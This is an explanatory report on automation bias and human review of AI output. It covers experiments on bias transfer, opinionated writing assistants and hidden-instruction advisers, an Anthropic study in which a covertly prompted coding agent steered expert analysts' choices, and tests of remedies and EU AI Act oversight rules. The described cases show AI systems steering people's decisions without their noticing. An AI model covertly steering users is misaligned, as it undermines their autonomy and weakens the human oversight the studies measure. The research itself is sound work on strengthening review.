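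Participants may have learned the AI's threshold for labelling a sample positive. A sample with 40% dark cells is fairly close to an even split, and someone who repeatedly sees such samples labelled positive may start to see them that way. The experiments used an artificial task and don't show how long the effect lasts, but there is some sign of it in real work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

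This makes it harder to measure the AI's effect by switching it off for a week. Reviewers who have absorbed its errors will miss them with or without it, so the AI will appear to do no harm. People who have never used the AI make a better comparison group.

### Learning a slant through repeated use

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced how a bias passed from people to an AI and then to other people. Their experiments involved 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants judged 53% of all sets to be more sad. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these judgements, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

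New participants first judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged 300 more with the AI. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed.

Their first answers also drifted, although they gave these before seeing the AI's answer for that set. The share they called sad rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, by which time their own judgements showed about three quarters of the AI's bias. Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer therefore keeps that answer from influencing it, but doesn't prevent bias picked up from the AI's earlier answers.

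The bias did not grow when participants saw other people's answers instead of the AI's. It grew when the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, or a person's answers as the AI's, but less than when participants knowingly worked with the AI. Both the label and the answers seem to have contributed. Glickman and Sharot point out that AI judgements vary less than human ones, which makes a bias easier to learn.

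They also partly explain when models amplify the biases they learn. When they trained the classifier on accurate labels with a slant of 3 percentage points, its own slant was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slant, it labeled every set sad. The slant was the only thing to learn from the random labels, so the best strategy was always to guess the more common answer. If language models behave similarly, amplification should be worst on subjects where the people who supplied the data disagreed or guessed.

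People who worked with an accurate AI in these experiments became more accurate, and Glickman and Sharot note that it can be rational to learn from a system one believes to be better than people. But people also learn the system's biases, often without realising it.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Opinions can shift in the same way. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions people expressed in their posts, which 500 independent judges rated, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

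*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) reports similar shifts in two later experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants noticed neither the bias in the suggestions nor its influence on them. The assistant also moved opinions more than the same kind of suggestions did as fixed text, so exposure to the arguments can't fully explain the shifts. Someone who edits an AI draft sentence by sentence is more like these writers than like someone who only reads the draft.

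Asking people whether an AI was helpful would not reveal that it had steered their decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser, each with one option designed to be best. Two of the advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points on financial decisions and 20 on emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants called these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one.

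### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Much professional work consists of choices with no single right answer. According to Anthropic's post *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert working with an AI agent still makes these choices, while the agent writes the code and runs the numbers. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), the paper behind the post.

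Fifty analysts who had passed a test on causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what, evaluated an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the members had enrolled. The board was deciding whether to roll the service out or discontinue it, and would need to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% to roll it out. It had not defined productivity, so each analyst had to choose a measure. They also had to make three other decisions to produce an estimate. Any of these four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points.

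For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which of two options the agent would favour. A hidden prompt told it to make the strongest honest case for that option, without misrepresenting data, and to back down if the data clearly contradicted it. The table takes the options from Turner (2026), *AI advice and expert judgment*, and the rates from an account by the Chinese outlet 新智元, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

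| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Each farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare them | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

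Overall, analysts went with the agent 86% of the time.

Both options were defensible and the AI was never wrong, so we can't calculate a catch rate from this result or say how much reliance on the AI would have been too much.

The coin flip makes it possible to measure influence anyway. Suppose 70% of analysts would choose yield per hectare if left alone. The agent favours that option for half of them and the other option for the rest. If the analysts ignored it, they would still agree with it in this share of cases:

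0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

Without the agent's influence, the analysts would agree with it 50% of the time whatever they preferred, so agreement well above that shows the agent influenced them. If the agent had argued for its usual preferences instead, 86% agreement might only have meant that it and the analysts had learned the same conventions.

The study's main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = Pr(analyst chooses A | agent favours A) − Pr(analyst chooses A | agent favours B)

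This came to 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. Unless some analysts chose an option just to oppose the agent, they would have made the opposite choice in about 72% of the decisions if the coin had landed the other way.

Many analysts had no prior view for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its preference first on 77% of decisions. In 38 cases, the analyst had already taken a side. Analysts switched sides in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them and in 6% of those where it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent argued for the opposite choice on two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

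The agent had instructions to argue for one side, so the 86% figure may be higher than it would be for an agent that merely has a preference. The analysts were also new to farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, which would matter more for a borderline result than for one this large.

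### The final recommendation

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about what the analysts should tell the board. When it favoured rolling out the service, 54% of analysts recommended a rollout, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. The paper's estimate of this effect is 17 points (p = 0.069), which doesn't meet the usual standard for statistical significance. The agent's preference also didn't significantly increase the share of analysts whose recommendation contradicted their own estimate (23 points, p = 0.110).

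The agent had probably had most of its influence by then, since the board's threshold left little room for argument once an analyst had an estimate. The preferences the agent had drawn for the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point flip rate. But it fits how the task worked, since an agent that decides how to measure productivity can change the recommendation without arguing for it.

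The analysts' own accounts seldom revealed any of this. Afterwards, without access to their conversations with the agent, they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident as those who had resisted at least once (71 versus 73 out of 100).

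People misjudged what influenced their decisions long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices anchored estate agents as strongly as they did students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it, citing the property's features and their professional judgement. Reviewers will give similar answers on a form that asks whether they relied on AI.

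### The analysts who worked without the agent

Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI. Six of them (55%) made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who had the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. Some press accounts present the extra errors and time as consequences of giving up AI.

The gap in errors is probably not due to chance, which would produce one this large less than once in a thousand times. But the 11 analysts had chosen to work without the agent, and they may have been less familiar with current tools, less practised at the task or different in some other way that affected their work. With only 11 people, the error rate for analysts like them could also be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The comparison is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it can't show how many errors the agent prevented.

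Even if the agent did prevent most coding mistakes, the main result would stand, because an agent can reduce mistakes and still decide what the analysis measures. An organisation that counted only mistakes would see a clear improvement but have no record of who chose what to measure.

### Persuasion or deference

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent's arguments persuaded the analysts or the analysts simply went along with the agent. The arguments were honest and often good, and most analysts could repeat them afterwards. Any analysts who changed their minds for a good reason did what a competent professional should do.

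However, repeating an argument is weak evidence that the argument led to the choice. An analyst who has to justify a decision from memory will probably use the only argument they heard, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like deference. Persuasion and deference probably both occurred, sometimes in the same analyst.

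An experiment that varied the agent's reasons could tell the two apart:

| Change to the experiment | If the arguments persuade people | If people defer to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent states a preference without a reason | They follow it much less often | They follow it about as often |
| The agent gives a reason that doesn't fit the data | They notice and resist | They follow it anyway |
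| The agent makes the best case for both options, then states a preference | They choose according to their own priorities | They choose the option it prefers |

Careful analysts who can be persuaded by the AI's argument need to see the opposing argument. Analysts who defer to the AI may need more time, or a reason to think the decision is theirs.

Expertise seems to help reviewers spot invalid solutions, but it doesn't help in the same way when the agent has picked one of two valid options. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, reports a study of 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output. Both studies are small,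 so the contrast between them is tentative.

### When many teams use the same model

The coin flips spread the agent's preferences evenly, so its influence on one analyst tended to offset its influence on another. In ordinary use, the agent's preferences aren't randomized. When the researchers ran it without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so many teams using it would all get roughly the same advice.

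The rates for the four decisions give a rough idea of what would follow. If teams followed a shared preference as often as these analysts did, and treated each decision separately, the share that made all four choices the agent's way would be:

0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81 = 55%

If 20 teams worked independently and were evenly split on each of four decisions, only one or two (6%) would make any particular set of choices. With an AI agent's influence, about 11 would make the same four choices. The true figure could be lower, because an agent that isn't told to argue may be less persuasive, or higher, because many analysts already share the agent's preferences.

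IT之家 reports that the researchers warned this could create a false consensus and make AI safety reviews less independent. Agreement between separate teams is convincing because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. If one model shaped all their analyses, ten reports that agree may be little stronger evidence than one.

Checking each report for mistakes won't reveal this, because every choice in it is defensible. Turner suggests that before analysts sign, they should be able to explain why each choice suits the question and how other choices would change the conclusion. Someone who compares the reports could then see whether they agree because the evidence is strong or because the analysts all made the same choices.

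#### Example (invented): six councils and one measure

Six councils each test phone sign-in on their benefits portals and agree to keep it if applications improve by at least 5%. Their analysts all use the same AI agent. It recommends counting completed applications per visit to the portal, because that excludes changes in how many people are looking for benefits. Five analysts accept this recommendation.

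On that measure, applications rise by about 9% in all five councils. The sixth analyst counts applications per eligible resident and finds a rise of 1%. Residents who can't sign in have stopped visiting the portal, so the first measure no longer includes them, but the second still does.

All six calculations are correct. A regional official who reads the reports sees five councils in favour and one outlier, and asks the sixth analyst what went wrong.

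## Choosing what reviewers see first, how they are warned and who they are

Five of the six councils' analysts accepted the agent's way of counting applications before considering another. An obvious remedy is to have analysts choose a way of counting before they consult the agent. Whoever arranges a review can also decide what reviewers see beside the AI's answer, what warnings they get and who the reviewers are. Researchers have tested all of these choices, and several remedies that worked in one experiment failed in another.

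### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In judge-first review, reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means making people think a case through instead of reacting to a suggestion. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provided early support, reporting that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Reviewers who already have an answer can use the AI's to update it, and should be less likely to anchor on the AI's.

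*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested judge-first review with an AI that got worse during the study. Thirty practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

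Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Judging first made no overall difference to accuracy. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the group that judged first was right on 52% of recordings and the other group on 65%. With 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The experiment is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but fairly good evidence that it gave little or no protection against this failing AI.

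The first answers explain why. They stayed about as accurate throughout, while the final answers got worse along with the AI. Participants often had the right answer and gave it up. On a yes-or-no question, the catch rate in judge-first review depends on two things:

catch rate = p × k

Here p is the share of the AI's errors on which the reviewer's first answer is right, and k is the share of those right answers that the reviewer keeps after seeing the AI's answer. A reviewer whose first answer is wrong agrees with the AI and has no reason to reconsider. If first answers in the last block were right on 75% of recordings, for example, a final score of 52% would mean that participants kept only about seven in ten of their right answers. Judge-first review ensures that reviewers form their own view, but they may still abandon it after seeing the AI's answer.

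Participants seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell from block to block even though their accuracy did not drop, and their trust in the AI fell more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to blame themselves for disagreements. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

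In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. They intended this as another sign that the system had broken down, but it may have confused people. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could also have contributed.

Participants in Lubos and colleagues' study also judged first and withdrew objections once they saw Llama 2's verdicts. Glickman and Sharot found that even people's first answers can drift towards an AI's bias.

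The recorded first answers can still be useful to someone other than the reviewer. If people working alone were right on three quarters of recordings, whatever the AI answered, they would disagree with it on 30% of recordings in the first block and 75% in the last. A manager could see this increase in the records even if no participant noticed it. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction. They add that judging first may help people keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes longer.

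The lists that reviewers draw up before reading a summary or a set of user stories are a form of judge-first review for documents. They may work better than a recorded yes or no, because an entry such as "people applying for someone else" stays on the list however persuasive the draft is. This is an inference from how the task works, and the heart-sound experiment neither supports nor contradicts it.

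### What reviewers see beside the AI's answer

An AI system can show its verdict, reasons, confidence, the evidence it found, or any combination of these. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these options in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate, with an AI fact-checker available to help. The fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

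The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and people without help were right on 75.1%. But the researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, and its accuracy on those was 60.5%, lower than people's. Of ten groups of about 72 people each, nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output and one worked without it.

Showing only the search results and quotations worked best. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that chance could explain. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help, even if they also saw a confidence score.

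A reader who sees quotations without a verdict has to decide what they prove. The quotations may also be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

The evidence that verdicts mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Overall accuracy with quotations was 73.3%, compared with 69.3% without help (p = 0.023). With nine kinds of help under test, chance alone could produce at least one difference this large nearly a fifth of the time. (The published gains for right and wrong verdicts also imply an overall gain of nearly six points, not four, so one of the figures may be a mistake.)

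The benefit disappeared as people gained experience, apparently because they had learned to do for themselves what the quotations had done for them. In a later round with the same pool of participants, people without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence reduced it.

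For the study's best-known result, Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict where it was confident and the majority vote of people elsewhere. Accuracy was 91.3% when the people had quotations and 89.3% when they had no help. But some of the people with quotations had taken part in earlier rounds, while the 89.3% figure used ratings from the first round. With practised people who had no help in the later round, the combined accuracy was 90.3%, so practice may account for about half of the two-point gain.

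A team reviewing an AI summary could copy this design by showing the analyst the relevant interview passages before the summary. But the AI would still choose the passages. Jain and colleagues tested single sentences, where the reviewer had nothing to find beyond the claim itself, so their result doesn't show whether the design helps reviewers catch omissions.

#### Two answers instead of one

Showing reviewers a second answer might remind them that the first could be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They used questions on which the model had low confidence, drawn from tests of general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The majority answer was right on 38.3% of questions when people saw both answers, up from 28.4% without help. The model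 alone scored 37.7%.

Most of that gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the rest, which was not statistically significant. Weighted by how often the model was right, the questions it answered correctly accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. People also anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

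Shi and colleagues, whose participants also saw candidate answers, found that the catch rate fell sharply. Both results can be right, because Xu and colleagues chose questions so hard that people working alone seldom answered them correctly, and so had few correct answers to give up.

Xu and colleagues also tried having the model split each question into smaller ones for people to answer. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories, but it produced no correct answers on the three deception tests, probably because the model split up the wrong thing. When asked whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about the gardening advice, so nobody was asked to consider whether the AI was being deceptive. An AI-written checklist for a review could leave out the main question in the same way.

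#### Arguments for both sides

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 192 people answer difficult two-choice questions after talking to a language model. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than the model, and those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time. A longer version of the paper (Recchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the arguments raised accuracy where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

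Jain and colleagues tested something similar by showing people two full outputs from the fact-checker, each arguing for the opposite verdict to the other. This neither helped nor hurt, whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong.

The experiments used different comparison groups, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Recchia and colleagues compared people who read both arguments with people who had seen output from the model without these arguments, while Jain and colleagues compared such readers with people who had no AI help. The experiments suggest that a second argument can undo some of the harm of a persuasive AI but doesn't give reviewers knowledge they lack. Adding one is useful if reviewers will see the AI's recommendation anyway, as analysts working with an agent usually do.

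#### Letting reviewers do their own research

Another option is to give reviewers time to check. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

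After about 16 hours of research each, people were right on 74% of questions without the list of research questions and 73% with it. GPT-4 alone was right on 75%, so accepting all its answers would have done just as well. The list may not have helped because its questions were mediocre. Where GPT-4 was wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

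People also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less for those. Several explained that they had found nothing against the answer, and one wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Finding nothing is a reason for slightly more confidence if the search had some chance of exposing a mistake. Suppose a search exposes 20% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident should rise to 79% after finding nothing:

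0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 79%

But their confidence should drop to zero on the wrong answers that the search exposes, so their average across all wrong answers should fall to 0.8 × 79% = 63%. The freelancers' average rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing, or counted support for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

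More time does little to help reviewers who don't know what would count against the draft. Before they start, they can write down what they would expect to find if the draft were wrong, such as a legal exception or a resident's complaint, then look for it.

#### When an explanation helps

People who know the subject may be able to use an AI's reasoning to catch its mistakes. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes research by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists performed best when the AI explained its diagnosis step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format that physicians use themselves.

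This appears to conflict with the fact-checking study, where showing reasoning together with a verdict increased overreliance. The results most likely differ because radiologists can compare each step with the scan and notice where the reasoning goes wrong. The fact-checkers were recruited online, had no particular training, and mainly took a well-written explanation as another reason to agree.

### General warnings and warnings about particular cases

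The easiest safeguard to add is a notice that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such notices in three experiments based on their earlier tissue-sample task. The AI again mislabelled ten of 60 samples, all ten with the same mix of cells. People then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

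In the first experiment, each of 175 students was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments used participants recruited online and a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table gives the share of samples of the affected mix that people got wrong.

| What people were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
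|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. Students who heard that 20% of recommendations were wrong differed clearly only from those who heard nothing about accuracy, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. Students who were told nothing relied on the AI more as the task went on, while those who knew the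 error rate stayed cautious.

The general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment but barely reduced them in the third while the AI was on. The two experiments used nearly identical messages and tasks, so chance may explain much of the difference. Pooling them gives error rates of about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, a modest benefit.

The evidence that a warning stops people from keeping the AI's bias is also mixed. In the third experiment, once the AI was off, people who had used it without a warning differed significantly from those who had never used it, while people who had used it with a warning did not. But the warned group's rate of 15% was exactly halfway between the other two groups' rates and did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's either. In the first two experiments, warnings made no significant difference to whether people carried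 the AI's bias over to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

The first experiment's messages did not make students worse on samples that the AI labelled correctly. But those samples were easy to judge by eye. A suspicious reviewer who can't check so easily would probably reject some correct work as well.

The main problem was that people did not know which of the AI's answers to doubt, even though they knew it could be wrong. Students who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time (the true figure was 17%) and still followed many of its errors. Jain and colleagues' participants overrelied on the AI's verdicts despite several notices that its output could mislead, and Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong.

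*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports Qazi and colleagues' second trial, which tested that kind of information with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic-light colour rating of each recommendation, based on the average of three language models from different families.

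Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged over all six cases. If the cues helped only on the three cases with errors, the gain on those was about 15 points. But green lights may also have led physicians to accept sound advice they would otherwise have doubted.

The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The second was an AI checker's rating of each case, which showed physicians where to look as well as prompting them to think. In signal detection terms, a general warning mostly lowers the response threshold, while a good case-by-case rating can raise sensitivity. But the rating depends on the accuracy of the three models behind it, and if all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician would see a green light beside wrong advice.

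### Who does the reviewing

Expertise usually helps, but job titles and years of service don't reliably indicate it. In the studies described earlier, the AI had less influence on the more experienced pathologists and radiologists. But experience made no measurable difference in the heart-sound experiment. Medical or legal experience also made no measurable difference among Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, though few people with only a little relevant background could be expected to answer specialist questions.

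Reviewers' attitudes toward AI also matter. In all three of Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who trusted medical AI more also followed more of its wrong advice, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.42. They answered the question about trust after the task, so following the AI without noticing its errors may have raised their trust. Beck and colleagues found a similar link, but they asked about attitudes a week before the task, so the task can't have influenced the answers.

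A more direct way to choose reviewers is to measure how well they do the task. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared their judgements of how alike faces looked with those of six facial-recognition systems. People are often asked to confirm the matches such systems propose. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), people varied widely in ability, and those with high scores agreed with the algorithms most. Dobolyi argues in the article that organisations need to measure how good a reviewer is, just as they would with an AI model.

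This is a good argument for testing reviewers, but the study did not measure how many false matches they would catch. High scorers may agree with the algorithms because both are usually right. High scorers could also be fooled by the same pairs of similar-looking strangers as the algorithms, which would make them less useful as a check than their scores suggest.

Agreement also sometimes depended on whether the faces were Black or white, and the pattern differed between systems. A reviewer with a good overall score could therefore still be weak on one group of faces, possibly the same group that the organisation's system handles badly.

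Professional experience can't replace testing when choosing reviewers. When White and colleagues tested passport officers in 2014, the officers were no better on average than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces. Their individual accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%, a difference that assigning the work by job title would have missed.

Skill can also be taught, at least for some tasks. In Jain and colleagues' study, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, a larger gain than any display they tested produced. Some of that rise may reflect which participants chose to come back, but a team choosing between a better display and more practice for its reviewers has good reason to consider the practice seriously.

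### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how well people could do the task alone. In the tissue-sample task, people working without an AI were wrong on only about 4% of the samples that the AI mislabelled for others. Those who saw the AI's labels only had to trust their own eyes, so a warning could help. On questions about surgery or Lojban, most people could not reach a sound view themselves, even when they were cautious or had 20 minutes to do research.

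People who can do the task can still accept the AI's errors if they don't trust their own answers. The heart-sound participants did better alone than with the failing AI, but they gave up correct answers to it because it was advertised as 96% accurate. In the catch-rate formula, evidence, training and better-qualified reviewers can raise p, the share of the AI's errors that people would get right alone. Warnings and case-specific ratings can raise k, the share of those right answers that people keep.

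#### Example (invented): two checks on a benefit application

The council's AI checks whether each application includes the required documents and whether the household's income is below the limit. Before seeing the AI's answer, clerks would correctly judge 95% of the applications where it is wrong about the documents, because they only have to open the file. They would correctly judge only 40% of those where it is wrong about income, because few of them know the rules for irregular earnings. Suppose they keep 80% of their correct first answers when the AI disagrees, as people did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed.

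Judge-first review would then catch 76% of the document errors and 32% of the income errors. Even if the clerks never gave up a correct answer, they would catch only 40% of the income errors. They might also start rejecting correct AI answers in favor of their own wrong ones.

The council keeps judge-first review for the documents. It sends the income checks to two specialists, who see the payslips and the relevant rule but not the AI's figure. A third specialist looks at every case where their answer differs from the AI's.

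### The measures compared

These results come from different tasks and use different scores, so a larger number in one row does not mean a better measure.

| Measure | Best evidence | Size of the effect | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-first review | Buçinca and colleagues for it, Schlicker and colleagues against | No overall gain on heart sounds; 52% caught in the last block, against 65% for people who saw the AI first | People abandoned correct first answers |
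| Evidence without a verdict | Jain and colleagues | 8 points better where the AI was right; no significant change where it was wrong | No benefit after practice |
| Verdict with reasoning | Jain and colleagues | 86% correct where the AI was right, against 71% without help | Lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong |
| The AI's top two answers | Xu and colleagues | Accuracy up from 28.4% to 38.3% | No significant gain where the AI was wrong |
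| Arguments for both answers | Recchia and colleagues | 73% correct, against 69% for people who only talked to the model | No better than the model alone; no gain over unaided people in Jain and colleagues' study |
| Online research with AI-written questions | Recchia and colleagues | 73% correct, against 74% without the questions | Confidence in wrong answers rose with or without them |
| Stating that 20% of answers are wrong | Vicente and Matute | AI's errors repeated on 13% of samples, against 29% with no accuracy information | Not significantly better than stating that 80% are correct |
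| General warning | Vicente and Matute | Errors cut from 30% to 17% in one experiment | Only from 35% to 32% in the next |
| Test accuracy and case-by-case ratings | *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | 7.6 points higher diagnostic scores | Untested where the rating models share the AI's mistake |
| More experienced reviewers | Radiologists in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 45.5% correct where the AI was wrong, against 19.8% for the least experienced | Experience made no difference on heart sounds |
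| Selecting by measured skill | Dobolyi and colleagues | High scorers agreed more with the algorithms | Effect on the catch rate not measured |

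## Testing a review process before relying on it

Every measure compared so far either failed in at least one experiment or remains partly untested. An organisation therefore can't learn from published results whether its own reviewers catch enough errors. It can't learn this from the law either, although the law has begun to require human oversight of some AI systems.

### What the EU AI Act requires

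Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text.

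The AI Act requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible, and a provider can meet that duty without showing that anyone catches errors. In the experiments on warnings, people who knew that an AI made mistakes still followed many of them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Context includes the time an employer allows for review, such as two minutes per document.

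A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of what people use it for. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to public benefits. Article 14 does not apply to either kind of system yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. High-risk systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

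Most generated requirements and summaries fall outside these rules. A tool that drafts user stories for a benefits portal, for example, does not assess anyone's claim. Summaries of individual cases come closer to being covered. The European Commission's *Essential Services* describes an AI system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. This is a listed use, but the Commission considers the system exempt because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

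The Commission's draft guidelines on classification do not generally let human involvement remove high-risk status, according to an article on Mondaq. But the exemption for case summaries assumes that officials will check the reports, and a tool that qualifies for it does not have to meet Article 14.

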